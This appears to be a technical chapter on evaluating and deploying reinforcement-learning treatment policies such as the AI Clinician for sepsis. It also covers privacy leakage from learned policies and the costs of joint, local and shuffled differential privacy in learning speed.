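Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-known test of these methods in medicine. Doctors use intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right doses are uncertain. The AI Clinician, developed by researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere, learned doses from the records of intensive-care patients. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. In each block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and picks the treatment, out of 25, with the highest estimated value for that state (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023).

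Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that an AI system had analysed 96,000 patients' records and matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. The system had not treated any of these patients, so the figure depends on off-policy evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* adds that fewer patients died when doctors' doses agreed with the system's in the records held back for testing. The review presents this as a sign that AI-based dosing far exceeds what doctors learn in a lifetime.

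Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations may die less often simply because doctors agree with the system more in easier cases. Suppose half the patients have mild sepsis with a 10% death rate and half have severe sepsis with a 40% death rate, whatever dose they get. If doctors agree with the system in 60% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, the death rate is 17.5% among patients whose doses matched and 30% among the others. Comparing patients with equally severe sepsis would remove the difference, but only if the records capture everything about severity that influenced the doctors.

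Another problem is limited overlap between the system's choices and the doctors'. A three-day stay contains 18 four-hour blocks, so even if doctors chose the system's dose 80% of the time, only about 18 patients in 1,000 would have received it throughout. In a similar study, *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, and all the learned policies withheld treatment less often. Evaluating such policies has to rely on the small part of the data where doctors also gave more treatment than usual.

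The dispute is visible in the papers' titles. The original title includes the claim that the AI Clinician "learns optimal treatment strategies", and the title of a critique listed by *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) repeats those words as a question. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described their achievement more modestly, as "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions", in a follow-up with further details, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

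Another weakness in how researchers prepare such data is that they divide records into fixed intervals, such as four hours, while doctors act when a patient's condition changes. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found in a simulated trial that this can produce policies that work only on that schedule. An evaluation on records divided in the same way cannot detect the problem, so it could wrongly persuade a hospital to start a trial.

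HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a newer model, trained on data from more than 3,500 patients and validated on nearly 11,000. Patients whose care matched the model's advice again had significantly lower mortality. With that many patients, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but care may again have matched the advice more often in easier cases. None of this evidence comes from randomly assigning patients to a learned policy.

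### Releasing a policy in stages

Developers can use records to identify a bad policy, but records are rarely enough to show that a new policy is good. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by giving the new policy no influence at first, then increasing its influence gradually.

The first stage is silent running, or shadow mode, in which the policy makes suggestions that nobody acts on. The hotel cooling controller ran this way first. The AI Clinician did too, according to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, and off-duty doctors reviewed its suggestions for batches of patients. Shadow mode reveals missing data, software faults and doses a doctor would consider dangerous. Patients still receive the treatment their own doctors chose, so it can't show whether they would have done better on the policy's suggestions.

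The next study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), was to enrol 64 participants and run the AI Clinician at the bedside in four intensive-care units. Its registry entry had not changed since February 2023 and listed the study's status as unknown.

Doctors can also reject the system's advice, so the patient's treatment depends on a mixture of the doctor's policy and the system's. The value of the system's policy alone may be a poor estimate of the mixture's value. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* examines part of this problem with an experiment on 24 patient scenarios.

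A randomised trial removes the problem of hidden severity because it assigns patients to policies at random. But a small trial can rule out only common harms. If 60 patients complete treatment without serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is still about 5%. Showing a benefit takes many more patients, about 2,600 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%.

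When people share a resource, developers can run switchback tests like Lyft's, but only if the effects of one period fade before the next. In a heating network, stored heat carries over, so engineers would have to discard the data from the first hours after each switch. A switchback would be useless for sepsis, because a death or organ damage in one period cannot be undone in the next.

After releasing a new policy, the operator monitors results and restores the old policy if they worsen. This limits harm but does not prevent it. Suppose the old policy injures 5% of patients and the new one 10%. A standard test needs about 150 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and by then the new policy will have caused seven or eight extra injuries. The operator also needs a current comparison, since injuries may rise for unrelated reasons, such as icy pavements. Keeping a small random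 group of patients on the old policy provides one, although the group's size makes the comparison less precise.

### When a learner has collected the data

Ordinary statistical tests assume that patients' results don't influence which treatments later patients receive. A learning algorithm violates this assumption by design. Suppose an app tries a message that works half the time, and tries it a second time only if the first try succeeds. If the first try fails, the recorded success rate is 0%. If it succeeds, the recorded rate averages 75%, because the second try has an even chance of success. These cases are equally likely, so the expected recorded rate is 37.5%, though the true rate is 50%. The recorded rate is too low on average because the app collects more data after a lucky first result but not after an unlucky one.

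Another problem is that pooling data across patients makes their records dependent on one another. If the app learns from its first 99 patients, their responses influence the messages sent to the hundredth. The usual formulas assume independence, so they can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Gazi and colleagues report partial solutions for simple pooling algorithms whose action probabilities change smoothly as data arrive. In these cases, standard estimates become accurate with enough patients, but they are less precise than they would be with independent patients. No method yet works for most learning algorithms.

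Importance weighting can correct the bias in the message example if the app records the probability of sending each message and never lets it fall to zero. A 10% minimum would keep single-day weights at or below 10, but some patients would then get messages that the app already estimates to be less effective.

Gazi and colleagues describe a general conflict between treating current patients well and learning how to treat future ones. Suppose an app assigned 980 of 1,000 patients to the message that seemed better and 20 to the other, and each worked about half the time. Even if we ignore the bias, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their success rates would be about 22 percentage points, compared with 6 if the app had split the patients evenly.

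Testing the learning algorithm itself before its next deployment is even harder, because different choices would have produced different data. Developers usually build a simulator from old records and run several candidate algorithms in it. One method finds the recorded situations most similar to the current one and copies what happened next in one of them. Such simulators typically assume that users' responses depend only on the current state and that the way users respond never changes, so they can make an algorithm that annoys real users over time look better than it is.

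### Approving a system that will change

Medical device regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, but a policy that keeps learning changes after approval. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

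The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. Article 43 exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes to certified products.

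These rules suit a policy that developers retrain at intervals. The plan could specify the test each version must pass, including an error rate low enough to account for repeated testing. For a policy that changes after every patient, the manufacturer would have to justify in advance the whole range of policies the algorithm might reach, for example by proving that it never does much worse than an approved baseline.

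## What privacy means for a system that learns from people

To test a policy in advance, an operator needs detailed records of what earlier users received and how they responded. A clinic that ran the walking app would hold 60 days of activity data for each patient, along with every prompt and its result. Facts about a patient can leak through these records, the policy the app learned from them, or the prompts other patients receive.

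### What can leak, and to whom

The operator's staff can read the raw records. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, received over 300 reports from UK health organisations of unauthorised access between January and mid-November 2026, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). Some employees had looked up people they knew. Changing the learning algorithm cannot prevent staff from doing this while the operator holds the true data.

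A trained policy can also reveal its training data, even to someone who can only watch it act. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained navigation policies on 20 invented floor plans, each a 49-cell grid, and tried to reconstruct the plans from the policies' behaviour. Their program generated candidate plans, worked out the best policy for each, and repeatedly recombined the candidates whose policies came closest to the target. It got 96% of the cells right when given the target policy's probability for every action, and 90% when given only the chosen action. Trying random plans for about as long and keeping the best match got 61% to 69% right. In other simulators, Pan and colleagues identified which of five to nine versions of a robot or road a policy had trained on, with 81% to 94% accuracy.

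For medical records, the more relevant attack is *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If an app trains only on people with diabetes and depression, membership reveals both diagnoses. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They trained policies on known data, then trained a classifier to recognise which records a policy had learned from. Its accuracy was over 84% for single records and over 97% for groups of records. Accuracy fell when they scrambled the order of steps within a record, so the sequence of events, which reinforcement learning needs, also helps reveal whether a record was used.

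Later work has found similar traces in language models. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers before and after training to infer which prompts were in the training set. Given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the method picked out the training prompt about 80% of the time. It was less reliable on prompts that the model could already answer, because training had changed those answers little. *Leaky Students* (2026) extends membership inference to on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them.

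These attackers had major advantages. Gomrokchi and colleagues could run the same training software on data from the same source, and Liu and colleagues had the model's weights from before and after training. None of the four studies attacked a policy trained on patient data, so they show that policies can leak, but not how much a clinic's policy would leak.

The prompts sent to other people are easier to observe. They reveal the most about patients in rare states, because the app cannot average those patients' responses with anyone else's. An attacker could also enrol as a fake patient and report whatever state they wanted to learn about.

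Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like*, made this kind of inference on working recommendation websites. They watched the public "related items" lists for a few items that a user was known to have. If the same new title rose in several of the lists at once, they inferred that the user had just acquired it. On LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing books, they could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or 6 with 90% accuracy. On a similar system that they built from Netflix ratings, they inferred 4.5% of active users' transactions with 90% accuracy. The attack worked best on people with unusual tastes, because changes in the list for an obscure book usually come from very few readers. These websites did not use reinforcement learning, but the leak has the same cause, since one person's data changed what everyone else saw.

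### Why removing names is not enough

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on 500,000 volunteers and removes their names before sharing the data with researchers. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a March 2026 newspaper investigation which found that researchers had accidentally posted this kind of data online dozens of times. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, a reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of one major operation to find their records.

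So little information was enough because few people share the same combination of facts. If the birth dates of 400,000 people are spread evenly over 30 years, about 1,100 of them were born in any given month of that period. If one in 5,000 had a particular operation in a particular month, the month of birth and the month of the operation together will usually match only one person.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". His statement is compatible with the reporter's result, because the volunteer was willing, but it is weak reassurance, since someone who identifies a stranger's record has no reason to announce it. Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification and that the organisation has played down this vulnerability.

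The walking app's records would be just as easy to match. Suppose the five activity bands are equally common and vary independently from day to day. A colleague who remembers a patient's band on six days can then rule out all but one in 5⁶ = 15,625 records, so in a group of 1,000, usually only that patient's record will match. Real activity is more regular, so the colleague might need to remember a few more days.

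### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a system's outputs, whatever else they already know. Let M be the procedure that turns patients' data into prompts and published results, and let D and D′ be any two sets of data that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of outputs O,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O].

The two datasets are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. Many algorithms satisfy a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side.

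At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so one person's data can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has a condition, and other patients' data reveal nothing about it. After seeing the output, the observer can be at most 73% sure. If the initial estimate was 1%, it can rise to at most 2.7%.

M must involve chance, because a fixed calculation whose result changes with one record would break the condition. The usual method is to add noise. If 40 patients responded to a message, the clinic can publish 40 plus a random number, typically about one or two in either direction at ε = 1. This hides any one patient's response while barely changing the total.

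A system that meets the definition can still reveal facts about people in general. If the app learns that night-shift workers ignore morning prompts, anyone can apply that finding to a particular night-shift worker, including one who never enrolled.

### Why the standard definition prevents personal treatment

The prompts are outputs too, and a useful prompt depends on the patient who receives it. Suppose half the patients have blisters and should rest, while the others should walk. The app already knows which prompt suits each group. Let p be the probability that it tells a healthy patient to walk, and q the probability that it tells a patient with blisters to walk. Changing one patient's data from healthy to blistered may change the probability of a prompt by at most a factor of e^ε, so

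p ≤ e^ε · q.

If the app is to be right with probability at least r for both groups, p must be at least r and q at most 1 − r. Therefore r ≤ e^ε·(1 − r), which gives

r ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 this is 73%, so out of 1,000 patients with one decision each, about 270 will get the wrong prompt. These mistakes don't become rarer as the app learns, because they aren't due to a lack of knowledge. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of patients. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proves this with a similar two-group example for ε below about 0.69. As *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) explains, the definition requires the learner to keep choosing every action with some minimum probability, however strong the evidence that the action is bad.

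A larger ε reduces mistakes. At ε = 5 the app can be right 99.3% of the time, which many clinics might accept. But an onlooker who saw the prompt could also guess the patient's condition with 99.3% accuracy. In this example the two figures are always the same, because the right prompt reveals the condition.

### Joint differential privacy

The patient who receives a prompt already knows about the blisters, so there is no need to hide them from that patient. *Joint differential privacy* restricts only what other people see. Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, extended it from one-step problems to whole courses of treatment. Let U and U′ be two sequences of patients that differ only in patient k, and let M₋ₖ be everything the app shows to anyone except patient k, including the final policy. For every set of outcomes E, the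 condition is

P[M₋ₖ(U) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M₋ₖ(U′) ∈ E].

The daily routine hardly changes. The patient's phone sends the true state to the operator, which sends back a prompt, and the phone then reports the true step count. The operator stores all of this but uses only noisy versions of its counts to plan for the next patient, so that patient's prompts reveal little about any earlier patient. This protection holds even if all the other patients pool what they have seen and submit false data to provoke revealing prompts.

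The noise would not protect patients if the app picked one random number at the start and added it to every running total of successful courses. If patient 41 saw the total just before patient 42's course and patient 43 saw it just after, they could subtract one total from the other. The random number would cancel, leaving patient 42's result. Vietri and colleagues use this example to show why the guarantee has to cover what earlier patients see as well as what later ones see. Shariff and Sheffet's version covers only what later patients see.

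Fresh noise for every total would prevent the subtraction, but patient 42's result would contribute to hundreds of separate releases, and each would leak a little information about it. The standard solution is to keep noisy subtotals for blocks of one, two, four, eight patients and so on. With 1,000 patients, each person's data enter only 11 blocks, and the app can compute any running total by adding about ten subtotals.

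Joint privacy does not protect against someone who sees the patient's own prompts. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* rejects it because, in its setting, a third party such as the platform observes each user's recommendation. For the walking app, the third party could be an employer who supplied the phone, or anyone who reads "rest your feet today" on the lock screen.

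### Local differential privacy

Patients who don't trust the operator need protection before their data leave the phone. Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works:

1. The operator sends the phone a complete policy, which lists what to do in every state.
2. The phone runs the policy on the patient's true data for the whole course.
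3. At the end, the phone turns the course into a summary, randomises it and sends only the result.
4. The operator combines the randomised summaries and calculates the next policy.

If X and X′ are any two courses of treatment and M is now the phone's randomiser, the condition is

P[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ O].

This limits what the operator itself can learn, which is a stronger guarantee than joint privacy. Treatment can still be fully personal, because the phone chooses each prompt from the patient's true state and never reports the choice directly. For example, it can tell a patient with blisters to rest every time.

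Garcelon and colleagues have the phone send noisy counts of states, actions and rewards, because randomising each day separately would produce sequences that no real patient could have followed. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (Richard, 2026) uses a simple scheme for one-step problems. The phone makes a list with a 0 for each of the app's 20 states, then changes the 0 for the patient's state to a 1 if the prompt worked. Before sending the list, it changes that 1 back to a 0 with probability 50% and, at ε = 1, changes each original 0 to a 1 with probability 27%. The operator typically receives a list with five or six 1s, most of them false.

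One such list reveals almost nothing about a patient, but the operator can learn from many lists combined. If the prompt worked for 200 of 1,000 patients in a given state, about 315 lists will show a 1 for that state, compared with 269 if it had worked for nobody. From the 315, the operator can estimate the 200 with a standard error of about 62. A trusted operator could instead add noise once, to the true count, and keep the standard error below 2.

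### Shuffling

An intermediary between the phones and the operator can reduce the noise required. Each phone randomises its message only lightly. The intermediary collects a large batch of messages, removes anything that identifies the senders, shuffles the messages and passes them on. The operator can't tell who sent which message, because each patient is hidden partly by the noise and partly by the other patients' messages. Garcelon and colleagues note that, roughly, each phone's guarantee can be weaker by the logarithm of the number of messages. If the phones must still meet a fixed local guarantee, shuffling does not improve accuracy.

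The patient no longer has to trust the operator, but has to trust the intermediary to mix the messages and not to collude with the operator. If the intermediary passed them on with names attached, the patient's only protection would be the light noise added by the phone. At a local ε of 5, that noise would change a yes-or-no answer only about once in 150 times. The system also has to wait for each batch to fill before learning from it. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) develops both approaches for one-step problems.

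| | Joint | Shuffled | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the prompt | The operator, from the true state | The phone, from the true state | The phone, from the true state |
| What leaves the phone | The true record | A lightly randomised message | A heavily randomised summary |
| What the operator holds | True records and noisy counts | A mixed batch without senders | Randomised summaries |
| Whom the patient must trust | The operator and its security | The intermediary | The software on the phone |

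*The middle column assumes that the phone runs the policy, as in the local version.*

### Encryption and federated learning

Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) list differential privacy, encryption and federated learning as the main defences for reinforcement learning. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data in transit or in storage, but it does not limit what the learned policy reveals once the operator uses it. Every attack described above on a policy or its recommendations would therefore still work.

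In federated learning, the raw data stay on the phones, and each phone sends only an update to the shared model. Unlike the local version of differential privacy, federated learning does not itself limit what the update reveals. For the walking app, the update could be a list of changes to the counts, which is the patient's record in another form. Both techniques control who receives the data, so they are useful in combination with differential privacy, which limits what the results disclose.

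### Repeat visits and families

The definitions protect one record or one course of treatment, and a person can have several. Shariff and Sheffet point out that if k records change together, the effect on the output can be roughly k times as large. A patient who takes four courses at ε = 1 therefore has a combined ε of 4, and an observer who started at 50% could become 98% sure of something that affected all four. Vietri and colleagues accept that more information leaks about returning users. The clinic can plan for this by setting a total ε for each person and dividing it among the expected visits, but this adds more noise for everyone.

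*Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that records also reveal the strategies of the experts who made the decisions. If a doctor treated 200 patients and each patient's record is protected at ε = 1, the doctor's combined ε is 200, which is effectively no protection. The paper's method protects everything from one expert as a single unit. It uses the opening parts of records without noise where it can do so and still protect each expert, and adds noise when it trains on the rest.

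If three siblings with the same inherited condition enrol at ε = 1, their records tend to agree, and an observer could become 95% sure that the family has it. Each sibling's privacy guarantee still holds in the narrow sense that adding or changing that sibling's record makes little difference. But if one sibling refuses to take part, the other two may disclose the condition anyway, and neither the joint nor the local version of the guarantee prevents this.

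### When the operator is hacked

Joint privacy assumes that the operator keeps the true records safe. Richard argues for the local version because even a trustworthy operator can be hacked, as the dating service Ashley Madison was in 2015, exposing the data of 32 million users. An attacker who copied a jointly private clinic's database would get the true records, however much noise the clinic added to its prompts, whereas a locally private clinic's database would contain only randomised summaries.

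Under joint privacy, a clinic could reduce the damage by deleting each true record soon after adding it to the noisy counts. But it would then lack the records it needs to evaluate a new policy with importance weighting, including the probability of each past action, just as it always would under local privacy.

In the local version, the operator usually writes the app, and in Richard's protocol it also chooses the randomiser. Patients therefore rely on the software to add the promised noise, and few of them could check that it does. The true data also remain on the phone, which can be stolen.

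### Requests for deletion

Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a database entry is easy, but the policy has already learned from it. The policy can be retrained without that record, although this is slow if requests arrive every week.

*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a faster alternative to retraining for policies trained on fixed records. It first adjusts the network so that its estimated values fall in situations from the deleted records and stay high in others, then fine-tunes it to keep its performance stable. On three simulated robot tasks, this took about 1.5% of the time needed for retraining and removed 94.8% of the targeted records, meaning that a membership test no longer detected them. That test, also by Gong and colleagues, makes mistakes, and they acknowledge that approximate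 deletion may not satisfy the law. The method also treats worse performance in a deleted record's situations as a sign of forgetting, which would be a strange aim in a clinic, where the next patient may be in the same situation.

Even full retraining without patient 12's data cannot remove all of that patient's influence if the app learned while it was in use. Patient 12's responses affected the prompts that patients 13 to 1,000 received, so their records still reflect those responses. To remove this influence too, the clinic would have to discard almost all its data.

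Joint privacy limits this influence in advance. At ε = 1, no set of later prompts and policies is more than 2.7 times as likely with patient 12's true data as with somebody else's, so fairly little influence remains after the operator erases the stored record. Whether a regulator would accept that remainder is a legal question. Shuffling makes the deletion request harder to carry out, because the operator cannot tell which message came from patient 12.

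## What privacy costs in learning speed and safety

The noise that hides patient 12's responses also makes the app's estimates less accurate, so the app needs more patients to learn the same thing. How many more depends mostly on whether the operator adds noise once to a total or each phone adds noise to its own data.

### Noisy counts and wider intervals

UCBVI plans entirely from counts, so a private version can keep the planning and add noise to the counts. Vietri and colleagues built the first learner of this kind with a regret guarantee under joint privacy. Their algorithm, PUCB, works as follows:

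1. For every state, action and day, it keeps running totals of visits, next states and rewards.
2. It adds noise to each total, using the block subtotals described earlier.
3. It calculates a margin E that is wide enough, with high probability, to cover the noise in every total.
4. When it plans, it adds the usual bonus for scarce data and a further bonus of roughly S·H·E divided by the noisy count. An action with a noisy count below 2E gets the full bonus of H, as if the app had never tried it.
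5. It treats the next patient with the policy that looks best and adds the results to the totals.

Quadrupling the number of visits halves the usual exploration bonus but cuts the bonus for privacy noise to about a quarter, so the effect of privacy on each decision fades faster than the effect of ordinary uncertainty.

The walking app would need 132,000 totals, but one patient's course adds to at most 180 of them, three for each of the 60 days. The noise in each total therefore has to grow only with the course length H, not with the number of totals. Dividing ε evenly among all 132,000 would add so much noise that every total would be unusable.

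Under local privacy, the phone sends noisy counts of which state followed which. Randomising each day's data separately would break what Garcelon and colleagues call the "temporal consistency" of a course. For example, the phone might report on Monday that the app sent a prompt, then report in Tuesday's state that no prompt was sent the day before.

Each day's report would also be almost entirely noise. If ε = 1 for the whole course, each day gets an ε of 1/60. With 20 possible states, a standard randomiser then reports the true state 5.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a state picked at random.

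The table applies the noise settings from Vietri et al. and Garcelon et al. to the app at ε = 1, with all 60 days pooled.

| Patients | Average visits per state and action | Typical noise, added by the operator | Typical noise, added by the phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 7,000 | 16,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 14,000 | 510,000 |

With 1,000 patients, neither version is usable. With a million, the noise the operator adds is about 2% of the average count, but the noise the phones add is still 85% of it, because each new patient's phone adds more.

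### Is joint privacy free in the long run?

The regret of PUCB is at most of the order of

H²·√(S·A·K) + S²·A·H³/ε.

Only the second term contains ε, and apart from logarithmic factors, it doesn't grow with the number of patients. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, derived bounds of the same form from a general recipe for private learners. Qiao and Wang then improved the first term to √(S·A·H³·K), which is the best possible even without privacy.

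The DP-UCBVI algorithm gets this improvement by basing its bonuses on how much later rewards vary, rather than using the worst case everywhere. Calculating that variation requires valid probabilities, but noisy visit counts can be negative or fail to add up. DP-UCBVI therefore replaces them with the closest consistent set of counts, then raises these slightly so that they are almost never below the true counts.

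Qiao and Wang describe the result as "privacy for free asymptotically". The privacy term stops dominating the bound once the total number of steps exceeds

S³·A·H⁴/ε².

With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 40 billion steps, or 4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the app, it is about 8.6 billion patients, more than the world's population. Until about 7.2 million patients have enrolled, the privacy term alone exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

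Vietri and colleagues also calculated how many patients PUCB may treat with a policy more than α points below the best. Privacy adds a term to this number, which equals the ordinary term when α = ε/S. For the app at ε = 1, that is 0.05 points out of a possible 60. The privacy term is comparatively small only when α is well below that. If a clinic accepts a policy within 6 points of the best, the privacy term is 120 times as large as the ordinary one.

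These figures may greatly overstate how much privacy must slow learning. The best known lower bound on the regret added by joint privacy, also from Vietri and colleagues, is of the order of S·A·H/ε. In the example with 100 states, an algorithm that achieved this bound would make the added regret negligible after about 40 episodes, and the true number lies somewhere between that and four billion.

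Simulations suggest that the regret added by privacy is well below the theoretical upper bound. Qiao and Wang ran DP-UCBVI on RiverSwim, a standard test with six states and two actions in which a swimmer tries to move upstream. Over 50,000 episodes of 20 steps, joint privacy added only a small, roughly constant amount of regret, although their own condition would have required about 3.5 million episodes at ε = 1. But the privacy term grows with the square of the number of states, so this result may not hold for larger problems.

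Another approach relies on the random noise that some algorithms add to their value estimates, instead of a bonus, in order to explore. Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026) proved in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* that this noise gives some joint privacy by itself. The guarantee weakens as patients enrol. With the app's numbers and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula gives ε of about 4 after 1,000 patients and 66 after 100,000. The proof also assumes that two patients can differ only in their rewards, not their states, which would leave much of the app's health data unprotected.

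### Local privacy multiplies the regret

Under local privacy, the cost does not fade. Garcelon and colleagues proved that regret must be at least of the order of

H·√(S·A·K) / min{e^ε − 1, 1}.

For small ε this is about 1/ε times the rate without privacy, however long the learner runs. But at ε = 1 the denominator is 1, so the result left open the possibility that local privacy does not worsen the rate.

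Richard ruled that out. For ε ≤ 1, regret is at least of the order of

H·S·√(A·K)/ε,

which is √S/ε times the non-private rate. With S = 100 and ε = 1, that means ten times the regret. Because the average loss falls with the square root of the number of episodes, the learner needs a hundred times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. For the app, with its 20 states, the figures are about 4.5 times the regret and 20 times the patients. Both results assume that patients respond in the same way on every day of the course.

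The extra factor of √S comes from hiding the state. If an operator knew which state a patient was in and only the reward was noisy, it could add the report to that state's total. When the state is private too, each report adds noise to the totals for all 20 states but useful information to at most one.

The penalty falls quickly as ε increases. For one-step problems, Richard's bounds match up to a small logarithmic factor. With 100 states, the formula gives a penalty of about 11 at ε = 1, 4.5 at ε = 2, 2.4 at ε = 3 and almost none at ε = 5. But at ε = 5, a phone's yes-or-no answer would be true more than 99% of the time.

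For longer courses, there is a wide gap between the lower bound on regret and the best regret anyone has achieved. The original algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues has regret at most on the order of H³·S²·A·√K/ε. Richard reduced this to H²·S²·√(A·K)/ε for ε ≤ 1. A tighter analysis removes a factor of H, and having each phone report less removes a factor of √A. The operator picks one day at random, and the phone reports only that day's state, the next day's state and whether the patient earned a reward. The phone doesn't need to report the action, because the operator sent a fixed rule and can look up which action it prescribes in each state.

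In the app, the report is a list of 800 bits. At ε = 1, about 215 of them are false 1s and at most one is a true 1. Part of the improvement comes from no longer needing enough noise to hide 60 days of data at once.

Richard's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H·S. With 100 states and ten steps, this is a thousandfold difference in regret and a millionfold difference in the number of episodes. For the app, the improved upper bound rules out the worst possible outcome only after about 2.9 billion patients. Richard suspects that the lower bound is closer to the truth, and that closing the gap will require algorithms that estimate values directly instead of the probability of every transition.

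The slowdown appears in experiments as well as in the proofs. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a problem with two states, two actions and two steps for 100 million episodes. At ε = 0.2, their algorithm's total regret still grew almost linearly, although the loss per episode was slowly falling. In the RiverSwim test, DP-UCBVI with local privacy took much longer to approach the best policy than the version with joint privacy.

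### Images, sensors and neural networks

The algorithms described so far need a separate count for every state. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, 2022) extended joint privacy to problems with very many states whose transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions. The learner then needs private totals only for the weights, and regret still grows with √K.

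He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, dropped the assumption of known functions. Their learner starts with a collection of candidate value functions and scores each on how well it fits the data and how much reward it predicts. It then picks one at random, favoring those with better scores, and acts on it for a whole batch of patients. Updating after every patient would use the first patient's data in every later choice, and each use would leak a little more information. Larger batches leak less but leave the policy out of date for longer.

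With the best batch size, privacy adds regret that grows as K^(3/5), faster than the √K of ordinary learning. The difference is modest, since K^(3/5) is only about four times √K at a million episodes. Nobody has shown whether a jointly private algorithm in this setting can make the added regret negligible compared with √K as K grows.

He and Zhou also found errors in two earlier papers that claimed √K for a related class of problems. The algorithms in those papers keep the number of policy updates small by updating only when the data have changed enough. But the data that trigger an update are also private, and the standard proof that updates are rare no longer works once those data contain noise.

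For one-step problems, *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) protects the whole sequence of published policies and uses each batch of data in one private update.

Engineers who train neural networks privately usually use a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a change to the network's parameters from each record. DP-SGD shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, averages the changes and adds noise. This limits how much one record can affect the network, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide that record's effect.

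According to *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025), reinforcement learning had no equally effective method as of January 2025. The paper adapts the idea to methods like PPO, which already limit the size of each policy update. A tighter limit on suggestions requires less noise but slows learning, so the designer has to balance noise against learning speed. The method uses each person's data for one update and then discards it, so the privacy loss doesn't build up.

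*Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rio, Barlier and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRIMORL, a method for training policies on fixed records. PRIMORL uses the records to train several private models of the environment, then trains a policy entirely inside those models. Because this second step doesn't use the records, the policy is as private as the models. Rio and colleagues tested PRIMORL on simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, with 30,000 recorded episodes for each task.

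| Task | ε | Reward compared with a non-private method |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 22.3 | 103% |
| Pendulum | 5.1 | 98% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 85.0 | 84% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 8.2 | 78% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 94.2 | 96% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 17.0 | 87% |

The rewards are respectable, but the privacy guarantees are weak. Even at ε = 5.1, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a particular person's record was in the data could become 99.4% sure. Rio and colleagues acknowledge that such values of ε are usually considered too large for a formal guarantee. They argue that the protection is stronger in practice, because an attacker would have to reconstruct a whole episode from the policy with little other information. That argument doesn't cover membership inference, which Gomrokchi and colleagues carried out with high accuracy on similar tasks.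 Rio and colleagues left tests against actual attacks to future work.

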